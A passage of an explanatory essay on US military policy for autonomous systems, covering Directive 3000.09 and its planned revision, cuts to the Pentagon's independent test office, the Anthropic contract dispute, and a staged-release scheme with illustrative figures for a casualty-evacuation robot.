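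The Pentagon has separate rules for weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A stretcher robot does not select targets, so it falls outside this definition.

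Many people misunderstand the directive, which neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS. Developers must either take such a weapon through a demanding review by senior officials or show that it qualifies for an exemption.

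The directive also allows early fielding, because the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense, a trade news site. A spokesperson told the site in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the requirement. Congress has since legislated on the notification of waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

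Pressure to revise the directive grew in 2026. At a Senate hearing in May, reported by The Cipher Brief, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. She doubted the directive was adequate for such rapid growth. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, replied that it "absolutely needs updating" and should distinguish between levels of risk. His examples were machines that search for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space that would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile.

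President Trump ordered the update on 5 June in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for robust AI systems and defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions", but it sets no level of performance and does not specify how far outside those conditions a system must keep working. It also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which leaves officials to decide which tests are unnecessary.

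Critics disagree about how much should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead. Gallego questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

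The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. No public sign of a revised directive had emerged by early December, so the 2023 version appears to be still in force. An unpublished revision is possible, because the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

### A smaller test office and a new command

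The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which also issued manual 5000.101, is the Pentagon's independent check on new weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Military Times reports that it had recovered to 45 by September. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that in January 2026 the cyber team had nine of its original ten posts, but the land warfare team had only five of its original 19.

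The number of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled, so the drop overstates the effect of the cuts. More worryingly, in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active projects on a fast-track route for buying new equipment, and its staff told GAO that the armed services might use that route to avoid tests. They also said they lacked some expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that cuts a robot off from its operator.

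GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a case of this, but a smaller test office is also less likely to find one, so the absence is only mildly reassuring.

While the test office shrank, Hegseth set up an organisation to field autonomous machines faster. Project Agincourt, which he announced on 30 September 2026, is to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders plan to nominate a commander by 7 January. According to National Law Review, they will also try a new way of buying equipment that brings operators, developers and manufacturers together for rapid testing and fielding.

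Bringing operators and engineers together could shorten the time between a failure in the field and its repair, which is one of the main benefits claimed for early fielding. A Senate committee has proposed a command along these lines, with its own authority over operational testing. But its officers would then test machines they were also under pressure to field, a conflict of interest that an independent test office exists to avoid.

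### The dispute over AI models in autonomous weapons

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to allow its model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but he gave no failure rates to support this judgement. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said that the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

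The Pentagon's reply was mainly about who decides how the military uses a model. Michael told the Senate hearing that Anthropic's terms ruled out work the department wanted to do, such as managing battles and directing interceptions. He said the company had also questioned the use of its software in a raid in Venezuela, which suggested to him that it was not a reliable partner. He added that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the department's terms. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. According to the new targeting doctrine, that could change because future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

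Amodei's concern about reliability was that a model would make mistakes, while Michael's was that a supplier would withhold it. Soldiers who depend on a machine need protection against both. The June memorandum tries to protect them from suppliers by requiring that no company be able to disable a system that troops rely on.

In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using its products in their work for the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes two conflicting rulings. A federal judge in California set aside one designation in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive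 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it. The judges were interpreting the law on suppliers, so their rulings don't settle how often a model would choose the wrong target.

### Between waiting and full release

An army can also field a machine for a few uses and learn from them. The Pentagon has moved some way towards this for counter-drone systems. Under a department release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk. They must treat delay as a risk in itself and give written reasons for any refusal. The release mentions no matching duty to explain an approval, so refusing a system takes more paperwork than approving one carelessly.

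For the evacuation robot, a staged release might look like this, again with invented figures.

| Stage | What the robot may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry supplies on routes too dangerous for crews | 50 runs with every outcome on record |
| 2 | Carry stable patients on surveyed tracks where each crew member would face a 10% risk of death | Fewer than eight patients lost in the first 20 evacuations |
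| 3 | Carry other patients or use other routes, adding one new condition at a time | The same limit for each new condition |

The first stage exposes the robot to real mud and jamming with nobody aboard. Starting with five robots instead of 200 would also limit the damage from a fault they all share.

The army should set the second stage's limit before the first patient is loaded, and withdraw the robot if it loses eight or more of 20 patients. A robot with a true loss rate of 20% has only a 3% chance of being withdrawn by mistake. The chance of withdrawal rises to 75% for a robot that loses 45% of patients, no better than a crew on that route, and to 98% for one that loses 60%. Lowering the limit to seven would withdraw 87% of robots that lose 45%, but also 9% of those that lose 20%.

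A rule based on the number of deaths takes effect only after people have died. The army should therefore also pause the whole fleet after a single failure that could recur in every robot, even if it happens on a supply run. One such failure would be a robot turning towards the enemy when its link drops.

None of this works unless someone records what happens, including the failed trips that published accounts from Ukraine seldom cover. The Pentagon does this unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but early fielding is much harder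 to justify if nobody collects the lessons. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The limits also have to change as the front shifts. If the fighting moves away and the risk to each crew member falls from 10% to 1%, the army should go back to sending crews on that route, even if the robot is working as well as before.
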